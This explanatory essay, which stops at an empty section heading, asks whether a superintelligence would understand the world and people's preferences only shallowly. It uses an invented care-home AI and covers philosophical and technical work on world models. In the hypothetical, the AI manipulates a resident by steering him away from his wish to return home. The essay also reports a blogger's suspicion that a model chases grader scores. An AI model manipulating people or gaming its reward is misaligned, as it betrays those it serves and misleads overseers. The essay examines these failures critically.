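# Whether a Superintelligence Would Understand the World Only Shallowly, and What That Means for Modelling Human Preferences

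## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Writers disagree about how much such a system would understand. Some hold that it could not outperform humans so broadly without understanding the world in detail, including what people want. Others see no reason why more skill would bring more understanding, and point to existing AI systems, which do difficult work and then fail in ways that suggest they understood little of it. Writers also disagree about whether a system that knew what people wanted would act on it.

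A small invented case helps to keep these disputes apart. Suppose that a company puts a highly capable AI system in charge of a care home with forty elderly residents. The system draws up the staff rota, orders food and medicines, assigns rooms, and talks with residents through a speaker beside each bed. The company gives it one instruction, to keep the residents content. To tell how it is doing, the system has the residents' complaints, the carers' daily notes on everyone's mood, and records of sleep and weight. After a year the complaints have nearly stopped. That record leaves three questions open:

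- Does the system understand how the home works?
- Does it understand what the residents want?
- Does it act on what they want?

The system can do well for a year without understanding the home. It may have learned from the records that a quiet corridor at night goes with sound sleep and cheerful notes in the morning, so it sends one of the two night carers home whenever the corridor is quiet. For months this does no harm. Then a stomach infection leaves the residents too weak to get up or ring, and the corridor is quieter than it has ever been. The system sends a carer home as usual, whereas even a carer in her first week would have wondered why nobody was stirring.

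Now suppose the system understands the home well enough to trace an infection back to the kitchen and forecast who is likely to fall. It moves Mrs Dunne from a noisy room above the road to a warm, quiet one at the back, predicting that she will sleep longer and that her blood pressure will drop. Both happen. But Mrs Dunne liked the noisy room because she could see her daughter's bus arrive from its window. She says nothing because she assumes somebody sicker needed the bed. The system misjudged what she wanted, even though all its forecasts were correct.

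Mr Hale's case is worse. He wants to spend his last months in his own house, and after listening to him for a year, the system knows this better than his children do. It also knows that a visiting nurse would make the move possible, and that telling him so would bring weeks of worry, family quarrels and bad mood notes. So whenever he brings up the house, it turns the conversation to the garden, and he brings it up less and less. The system could not have steered him away from the wish so smoothly if it had never noticed it.

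The remedies differ as much as the failures do. Wider experience of illness might have put the night rota right, and a conversation with Mrs Dunne might have saved her room. More information about Mr Hale would only improve the steering. The questions come apart in the other direction too: a system could pursue the residents' wishes for their own sake and be mistaken about what those wishes are, as devoted relatives often are. (Whether a superintelligence could misread an instruction like "keep the residents content" at all is a further dispute, familiar from Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world's resources into paper clips, which Quanta Magazine retold in 2022.)

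### What the terms mean

The definition of superintelligence sets a standard of performance. It includes the word "almost" because at some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, a careful human is already perfect. It doesn't specify how the system reaches its results, so it leaves open whether the system would understand what it was doing. A system could also outperform humans without knowing everything. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of prediction, counts the behaviour of the human brain among the things that even unbounded cognitive ability could predict only up to a limit.

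The definition may not settle whether a superintelligence would know what people want. There is some reason to think it does, because working out what Mrs Dunne wants is a cognitive task like any other. But we can mostly score a system only on its guesses about what people will visibly do or say. The system guessed correctly that Mrs Dunne would not complain, and it could have done so without knowing what she wanted.

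A world model is internal information that a system can use to predict how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that researchers apply the term to learned simulators and video generators, and that some see an implicit world model even in a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions. Zhu defines the term broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

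The part about the system's own actions matters in the care home. A system that has only watched the place can forecast that few residents will come down to breakfast on a Sunday. To forecast what will happen if it moves breakfast to nine o'clock, it needs to know how the home responds to a change. Zhu writes this knowledge as a probability distribution,

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e),$$

which gives the chance of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$ when the system takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ of a particular environment $e$, here the home. The system seldom sees the state itself. It receives observations, such as a complaint or a line in a carer's notes, and has to infer from their history what lies behind them. And a world model can leave a great deal out. On Zhu's account different models cover different parts of the world, at different levels of detail, according to what is useful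 for the predictions and decisions in hand.

Predicting an environment that contains people involves predicting those people. A reaction model predicts what people will say, choose or do in response to something. A preference model represents what people want, including what they would want if they were better informed. The system had a sound reaction model of Mrs Dunne but a faulty preference model of her. A preference model has to cover more than what someone has said and done. Mr Hale, for example, has never asked for a visiting nurse because nobody has told him that he could have one, but he would want one if he knew.

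In this debate, caring means that a system pursues people's preferences or welfare for their own sake, rather than only using them as facts. It implies nothing about feelings. Zhu's notation makes this distinction exact on paper. The term $p$ describes the dynamics of the environment, while a separate reward function, $r_g(s_t, a_t)$, measures progress on a task $g$. Zhu takes the reward as given and notes in a footnote that designing a suitable one is an engineering problem. The same $p$, which includes Mr Hale's wish as a fact about the state of the home, could therefore serve a manager whose reward rises when Mr Hale returns to his house or one whose reward rises when the mood notes improve. Whether a trained system separates dynamics from reward as cleanly as the notation does is an empirical question.

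How much caring would be enough depends on what the system can do. A manager with few options may treat residents well because complaints and inspections leave it little choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, set a much stricter condition for a system that could reshape the world. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's online supplement, argues that people would flourish under such a system only if the outcome it most preferred, among all those it could bring about, included flourishing people.

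### How companies train language models

Much of the argument concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. To make one, a company collects an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and this repeats over the whole collection. The probability of a full text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, $p(x_0, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$, so a program that predicts each token well has also learned which whole texts are likely. The company then trains the program on examples of the behaviour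 it wants. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, in which the program produces answers, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, or from people who rate the answers, often through a second program that has learned to imitate their ratings.

The later stages of training change what the program does. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is an obscenity. GPT-2 and the first version of GPT-3, early OpenAI models trained only to predict text, would tend to supply that word. ChatGPT may well assign it a high probability too, but its later training discourages swearing, so it often ends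 the joke differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this steering, as opposed to pure prediction.

We can infer little about what goes on inside the program even from the prediction stage. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares that stage with the way human brains learn. When someone foresees that a tiger is about to pounce, the prediction comes from neural circuits that nobody fully understands, and the person experiences it as thinking.

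Zhu describes how training a program to predict text could give it a world model without anyone intending that. Written records are full of actions followed by their results. When a nursing diary reads "gave her the new tablets at eight, and by ten she was", the program can predict the next words well only if it has picked up something about what the tablets do. If the text breaks off before the action, the same training teaches the program which action a nurse would take. Zhu cautions that standard training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions over long stretches of time or about unfamiliar interventions, and the night with the infection was unfamiliar in this way.

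AI models are rapidly getting better at the skills useful for AI research, and those skills are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR. In a pilot on a single programming task, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

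### Two opposed intuitions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for deep understanding using the example of an online interview transcript, in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer, a program has to predict the silent thinking, including how the professor interprets the question, what he knows of physics and how he applies it. If the program can predict an answer that has never appeared before, which it couldn't do from memorised text, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. By the same reasoning, a system that could outperform humans in every domain would need a good working model of most of what humans deal with, including people.

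The argument holds only if the system predicts the professor's answers well enough. A program could learn his phrasing and his textbook answers, miss the original ones, and still predict most of the transcript well. The example doesn't show how well a system must predict before it has to understand.

The contrary intuition starts from systems that already exist. *against llm reductionism*, an essay written to dispute this view, describes it as the claim that what happens inside language models is "shallow", a matter of pattern matching with no understanding behind it. The essay separates that claim from the position of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the technology, who denies that the models are so brilliant in the first place and dwells on how unreliable and untruthful they are. The shallowness view can grant the brilliance. If a program can already do this much without understanding,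 the thought runs, a later one could do far more on the same terms. (Philosophers have several tests for deep and shallow understanding; roughly, deep understanding still works when circumstances change, as the rule about quiet corridors did not.)

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a recent example that seems to fit this intuition. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he says that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. He also suspects that the model pursues whatever an automatic grader will score highly. The first fault would be not knowing what the user wants, as with Mrs Dunne's window, while the second would be pursuing something else, perhaps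 despite knowing perfectly well, as with Mr Hale's house. A user who receives the wrong work cannot easily tell which fault caused it.

Someone who believes that superintelligence requires deep understanding can accept that present systems fail in all these ways, and say that pattern matching will stall well before it beats the best humans at almost everything. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could have only shallow understanding has to hold that pattern matching could reach that level. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear whether language models will become superintelligent. They point out that critics once said language models could think only in a single pass, whereas models now produce long chains of reasoning and go back over them. They also expect that some other design may succeed if this one does not. In that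 case, the weaknesses of today's models would be evidence about a superintelligence only so far as its design shared them.

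## What counts as shallow or deep understanding

Critics who call a system's understanding shallow may mean any of four things. The system may have stored its answers without learning the rule behind them. It may know which things go together without knowing what changing one of them would do. It may understand only some parts of its subject. Or it may do everything right although what it handles means nothing to it. One of these complaints can be true of a system without the others, yet writers often use evidence for one to support another.

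### Stored answers and compressed rules

A system relies on stored answers when it holds each answer separately and cannot answer a question missing from its store. It has a compressed rule when a procedure much smaller than the list of answers generates all of them, as well as answers to new questions. The usual test is to leave some questions out of training and ask them afterwards.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that is the purest case of storage. He uses it to argue against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can pass a Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers write out every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one of them talks sense throughout. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations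 that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine can keep this up for an hour against any judge, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

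The store would have to be very large. Block borrows an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, so the number of possible strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

For comparison, McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts the volume of the observable universe at about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus. If each of those cubes could hold a whole conversation, the collection would still fill about $5 \times 10^{1314}$ universes. If the programmers prepared a single reply to each thing the judge might type, only the judge's fifty sentences would multiply, and the number would fall to $10^{750}$, still far more than the universe could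 hold. McDermott, who lets the judge type longer messages and make up names, counts roughly $10^{367}$ possible messages per turn, or $10^{18{,}350}$ over fifty turns. (He gives $10^{17{,}500}$, which doesn't match his own factors, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and moving information, that a machine that only memorised could pass a Turing Test of no more than a few seconds.

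Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is fair, but it makes the machine of little use as a warning about superintelligence. A real system could not outperform people at almost everything by storage alone, and would have to compress what it had learned.

McDermott's main objection to Block raises a hard case. Suppose that cognitive science one day yields a program that models a human mind. A programmer could apply mechanical rules to transform it so that it computed less during a conversation and looked up more of its replies, until only a table remained. The replies would come from the original program rather than a team of writers. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program, because the table is that program in a faster form with a shorter lifespan. One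 could reply that the thinking went into making the table. But the case does show that finding stored answers inside a system doesn't settle whether a rule produced them. The program and the table differ more clearly in what they can do, since only the program could continue the conversation into a second hour.

Researchers have watched a trained network go from storage to a rule. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every training example right and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around ten thousand passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Inside, it had come to treat each number $a$ as an angle,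 $2\pi k a/113$, and to combine angles using the formulas for adding them, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

The network scored each possible answer $c$ by $\cos\left(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\right)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network therefore added up the scores for five different values of $k$, because only the correct answer scores well at all five.

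The network made this change only when the researchers penalised large internal numbers during training, which discouraged it from storing memorised sums. So a network that can learn a rule may still not learn it if training doesn't discourage memorisation.

### Correlations, interventions and counterfactuals

A compressed rule can track the wrong thing. The rule of sending the night carer home whenever the corridor was quiet was compressed, and it worked on new nights until the residents fell ill. It captured a correlation between silence and sound sleep, but not what made the corridor silent.

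The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie explain for general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018). Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, written $P(y \mid x)$. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if we made something the case, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case that has already happened would have gone had something been different. Pearl holds that we cannot use answers at one level to answer questions at the next unless we add assumptions about what causes what.

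For example, a care home might have forty residents, ten of whom would sleep four hours a night without sleeping tablets, while the other thirty would sleep seven. The nurses give tablets to the ten, who then sleep five hours. The records therefore show five hours of sleep with a tablet and seven without. A system can use these records to predict that a resident who takes tablets will probably have a short night. But if it used the same comparison to decide who should get tablets, it would stop them, and the ten residents would go back to sleeping four hours.

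Now suppose a proper trial finds that the tablets raise the chance of a fall from one night in a hundred to two. A resident took a tablet last night and fell. Would she have fallen without it? At most half of the falls among people on tablets would have happened anyway, so the chance that she fell because of the tablet is at least a half. It could be as high as one, if the tablets prevent all the falls that would have happened without them, by keeping restless people in bed, and cause new ones by making others unsteady. Narrowing this range would take more than the trial. We would need to know how the tablets cause falls and what happened in her room.

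Questions about preferences are often like this. To know what Mr Hale would want if he knew about the visiting nurse, the system has to predict the effect of telling him, and his past remarks about the house are only a partial guide.

To test a system's knowledge of interventions, researchers can make a change and compare the result with the system's prediction. This is harder with language models because their training text includes reports of experiments. A model may correctly answer that sleeping tablets lengthen sleep because the trial was in its training text, yet be unable to work out the effect of a change that nobody has written up, so the test needs to use a change that the training text doesn't cover.

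*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, describes an octopus that is supposed to fail such a test. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the line and answers in place of one of the islanders, and its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

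The story contains two claims, one about what the octopus can do and one about whether words mean anything to it. The first is that the octopus will be useless in a new situation where somebody has to act. The obvious reply is that this octopus has read very little, whereas current language models are trained on millions of documents that mention bears, sticks and emergencies, and they give sensible advice when asked the islander's question. This reply doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a system might give good advice even if the word "bear" meant nothing to it. Some philosophers dispute that claim too, because they think grasping a concept is mainly a matter of mastering its connections with other concepts. Beckmann and Queloz note that some writers find this view well suited to language models.

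### Patchy and uniform accuracy

A model has uniform accuracy if it is about equally reliable wherever the system might need it. A patchy model is accurate in the parts that the system's tasks depend on, and wrong or missing elsewhere. Every world model leaves something out, and a gap matters only if the system will one day have to act there. The care home's system, for example, can do without a model of the plumbing until it has to deal with a burst pipe.

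A single success rate hides such gaps. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose scoring AI agents separately on five abilities, among them keeping track of earlier facts and changing strategy after a failure. For each ability they specify a disturbance, such as planting a fact that contradicts a later one, or feeding the agent different kinds of error to see whether it tries something else. A good agent changes its response when the disturbance is relevant and otherwise keeps it. Upreti and colleagues expect agents with the same overall score to differ on the separate abilities and to fail in different places. They have not yet tested this, and they say their scores do not settle whether an agent understands.

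In language models the patchiness also affects how the program arrives at its answers. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they sort what researchers have found inside these models into three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
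- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also follow a changing situation, such as the position in a board game.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule, as the network did with its clock sums.

Mechanisms from all three tiers run alongside memorised passages and crude rules of thumb. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a mechanism that estimates the total at about 92 with others that work out its last digit. This works well enough for sums. In logic, researchers found a mechanism that handles the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. This is hard to fit with the idea of a patchy model, because the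 model contains the right rule but doesn't reliably use it. An examiner who found the failure might conclude that the rule was missing.

Beckmann and Queloz say that even broad success in behaviour cannot reveal whether a model relies on a few unifying rules or on many shallow ones. That may be too pessimistic, because the shallow rules should fail under some changes in conditions that the unifying rules would survive. But an examiner has to think of the right changes to test, and nobody would think of them all. Looking inside the model can help. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz report, removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. So it may be possible to estimate how much of a given success comes from memorisation.

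### Good behaviour and inner comprehension

Suppose a system passes all these tests. It handles new questions, predicts the effects of unfamiliar actions and has no gaps that anyone can find. One can still ask whether it comprehends anything, in the sense that a word or a person means something to it, and whether it has experiences.

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* that a computer program can never be enough for understanding. His target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rule book, which he uses to work out which symbols to hand out in response to others. He doesn't know that the writing contains stories and questions, or that he is handing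 out answers. Nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing he lacks.

The best-known reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that he is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that nothing in him would understand it. A poor chess player who memorised a strong chess program and worked through it by hand would beat much better players without being able to explain any of the moves. This example shows only that a skill can belong to a process and not to the person carrying it out. The two sides disagree about whether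 the same is true of understanding, and each can accuse the other of assuming the answer.

Searle also denies that the computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. He would receive the camera's signals as more shapes to match against the rules. He differs here from Bender and Koller, who objected that the octopus had never connected words with things. If Searle is right, seeing the islands would not help the octopus understand, though it might well help it give advice about the bear.

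The Chinese Room bears only on comprehension. Searle says that his argument holds whatever formal principles the program uses, so the rule book could contain compressed rules and sound causal knowledge, with no gaps. Block makes a narrower objection, that looking up prepared replies doesn't count as intelligence. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent if its makers gave it ways to learn and solve problems. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour and that its inner processes are irrelevant. That position has more trouble with another machine Block imagines, a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. Unlike a table of prepared replies, it might keep conversing for years. Block is inclined to deny that this computer is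 intelligent, but its conversation would not reveal any lack of intelligence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that comprehension is a further ingredient of this kind. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that it comes in degrees and is built out of competences. Someone who understands the hamburger story can answer questions about it, retell it in other words, notice a mistake in somebody else's retelling and say what the man would have done with a better hamburger. On Dennett's view, no single one of these abilities marks the point where comprehension begins, and someone who has enough of them needs nothing further to understand the story.

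Searle had already granted that understanding has degrees. He says he understands English fully, French less well and German less again, but that an adding machine's understanding is zero. Dennett's account is more persuasive if comprehension means being able to do things with what one knows, because abilities grow by small steps. It is less persuasive about experience, since it is not obvious that adding enough abilities must produce any feeling. Their disagreement also explains why Beckmann and Queloz's findings will not convince everyone, since someone who sides with Searle can accept every detail of the three tiers and still call them connections among symbols that mean nothing to the model.

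### Which contrasts matter to the people affected

Searle stipulates that nobody outside the room can tell its answers from those of someone who understands Chinese. Similarly, if a company replaced the care home's system with one that truly understood but behaved identically in every possible situation, Mrs Dunne would get the same room and Mr Hale would hear the same talk about the garden. So the Chinese Room gives us no reason to expect a superintelligence to be less capable or less dangerous. It bears on whether such a system has a mind, and perhaps on whether anyone could wrong it. It could also matter to a lonely resident who believes that the system she talks to knows what loneliness is. She may be mistaken about that even if everything it says helps her.

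The other three contrasts affect what happens to people. Of these, reliance on stored answers is the least worrying in a superintelligence, because a table like Block's would be too large to work as a general method. A system could still use stored answers in places. Patchiness is unavoidable, and its harm depends on where the gaps are.

Confusing correlations with the effects of interventions is especially dangerous in a system with power. A forecaster who only watches the home can rely on correlations while the home stays the same, but a manager who acts on them changes the home, and may change the conditions under which they held. The more of the home a system can change, the less it can predict from past records and the more it needs to know about causes. With that knowledge, the system would have kept the second carer on duty during the infection. It also used causal knowledge to steer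 Mr Hale away from his house, since it had to know how changing the subject would affect him.

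## Proofs that capable agents must model their environment

A manager that keeps changing the care home needs to know what causes what. Several researchers have tried to prove that every successful manager must have such knowledge, whoever built it and however it learned. They specify a set of tasks, suppose that an agent does well at them, and show that an observer could work out from the agent's choices how its environment behaves. The agent must therefore contain that information in some form. The proofs assume very little about the agent's design, so they would also cover a superintelligence that met their conditions.

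### The good regulator theorem

The classic result comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. People often read the title as proof that nothing can control a system without a model of it.

Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have one fixed response to each state of that environment. The list of states and responses counts as the "model", but the response may be the same in every state. Suppose the care home is so well insulated that a heater on its lowest setting keeps it at twenty degrees all year. A system that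 always leaves the heater on low is a perfect regulator, but nobody could learn from studying it whether it was snowing outside.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the same criticism. Its theorem and the later ones avoid it by requiring more of the agent. A single steady task may have a trivial solution, such as leaving the heater on low, but that solution will not also serve the breakfasts or get the home through a power cut.

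### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must make a decision from partial information. How well the decision turns out depends on the environment, which they represent as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. They then change the environment by fixing a variable at a certain value, shifting it by some amount, or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent learns which change has occurred but cannot practise under it. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best achievable.

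They prove that if regret stays low under all these changes, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables affect one another and the probabilities involved. When regret is small, the possible error in the model is roughly proportional to it, and the error is zero for a perfect agent.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the care home's system decides each evening whether to keep a second carer on overnight, and that she is worth her wages only if the chance of an emergency exceeds 10 per cent. We tell the system that a draw will decide between a night with a stomach infection in the home, which has probability $q$, and a night when no emergency can happen. The system should send her home when $q$ is close to zero. Suppose that as we raise $q$, it starts to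 keep her at $q = 0.25$. At that point 0.25 times the chance of an emergency during an infection must equal 0.1, so the system is acting as though that chance were 0.4, even though it never reported this figure. By using draws between other changes, Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the network, including causes that the agent cannot observe.

Their own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what it has done. To judge who is at greatest risk, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that matched her on every such ward would need similar knowledge. Similarly, telling the care home's system about the infection would not have helped unless it also knew that sick residents are quiet.

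Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, by which they mean a causal model. Their theorem requires an agent to succeed under changes to every relevant variable, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may get by with less knowledge. An agent with any regret above zero may also miss weak causal links. The theorem has finely tuned exceptions too, such as a variable that makes results more erratic without changing their average.

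The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. This assumption holds for a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but not for a manager who moves residents from room to room. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that alter the environment.

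### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues vary the goals instead of the conditions. Their environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees its current state and takes one of at least two actions. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

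The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several such sub-goals in order, and their number is the goal depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a long series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, the robot needs some idea of how likely each option is to work.

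The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance:

$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\,\Pr(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds}).$$

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, so it may still fail often at a hard goal.

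Richens and colleagues extract a probability from the agent by giving it goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a wakeful resident is to fall asleep after a cup of warm milk. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button now and have her fall asleep after at most $k$ of the next fifty cups, or press a red button and have her fall asleep after more than $k$ of them. The buttons only commit the agent to one outcome. Afterwards all it can do is keep bringing the milk, so to do well it must press the button for the more likely outcome.

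We begin with $k = 0$ and raise it. The system presses red at first, then at some point switches to green. A perfect system switches at the median number of successes. If that number is 25 out of fifty, the milk works about half the time. We repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to get a whole world model from the system's first moves. Each cup adds two sub-goals, one for bringing it when she is awake and one for the result, and the button adds one more, so fifty cups make a goal of depth 101.

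An imperfect system may press the wrong button when the two sides are nearly equal. But if it presses green, the chance of at most $k$ successes must be at least $1-\delta$ times the chance of more than $k$. A similar condition holds when it presses red. So if it switches at $k^*$, and $X$ is the number of successes, then

$$\Pr(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

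The right-hand side is 0.5 for a perfect system and about 0.474 for one with a failure rate of 0.1, so the switch can stray only a little from the median. In $N$ attempts the average number of successes is $NP$, and a standard result, Chebyshev's inequality, limits how far $k^*$ can lie from that average:

$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

The estimate of $P$, written $\hat P$, is $k^*/N$. Dividing both sides by $N$ and replacing $N$ with $(n-1)/2$ gives the theorem's bound:

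$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound gives these figures:

| True probability $P$ | Largest possible error | Error divided by $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |

If the milk works half the time, the estimate must fall between about 0.425 and 0.575. (The bound is loose here, because a system with this failure rate would have to switch at exactly 25 cups, which gives the right answer.) But if one cup in a thousand causes an allergic reaction, the error may be nearly five times the probability itself. In fact, the system makes the same choices in the fifty-cup bets as it would if the reaction never happened, and the same is true of anything rarer than about one in eighty. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of $P$ for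 the one-in-a-thousand reaction would require goals of depth 222,000.

The bets miss rare events because each one offers only a choice between the event happening and not happening. If a system also had to choose well between betting on an allergic reaction and betting on ten heads in a row from a fair coin (about a one in a thousand chance), it would need to know roughly how rare the reaction was. So whether a system learns a rare fact depends on which goals it has to handle.

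Greater goal depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best achievable success rate on goals of depth 10,001 would still have an error of at most 0.022 on an outcome with a probability of 0.5.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on randomly generated environments with twenty states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method worked on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices but gives no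 evidence about agents without one.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues caution that the agent need not use that information to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. A gigantic table like Block's conversation machine, listing the right move for every goal and history, would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract the same probabilities from it, so the theorem doesn't show whether an agent relies on stored answers or a compressed rule.

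The probabilities also don't generally show which of two features of the same state causes the other, since they describe what happens after an action. If silence and sound sleep always go together, an agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their theorem would not have protected the residents on the night of the infection, because the system saw only a quiet corridor, and the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that its environment never changes.

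### Agents that look one step ahead

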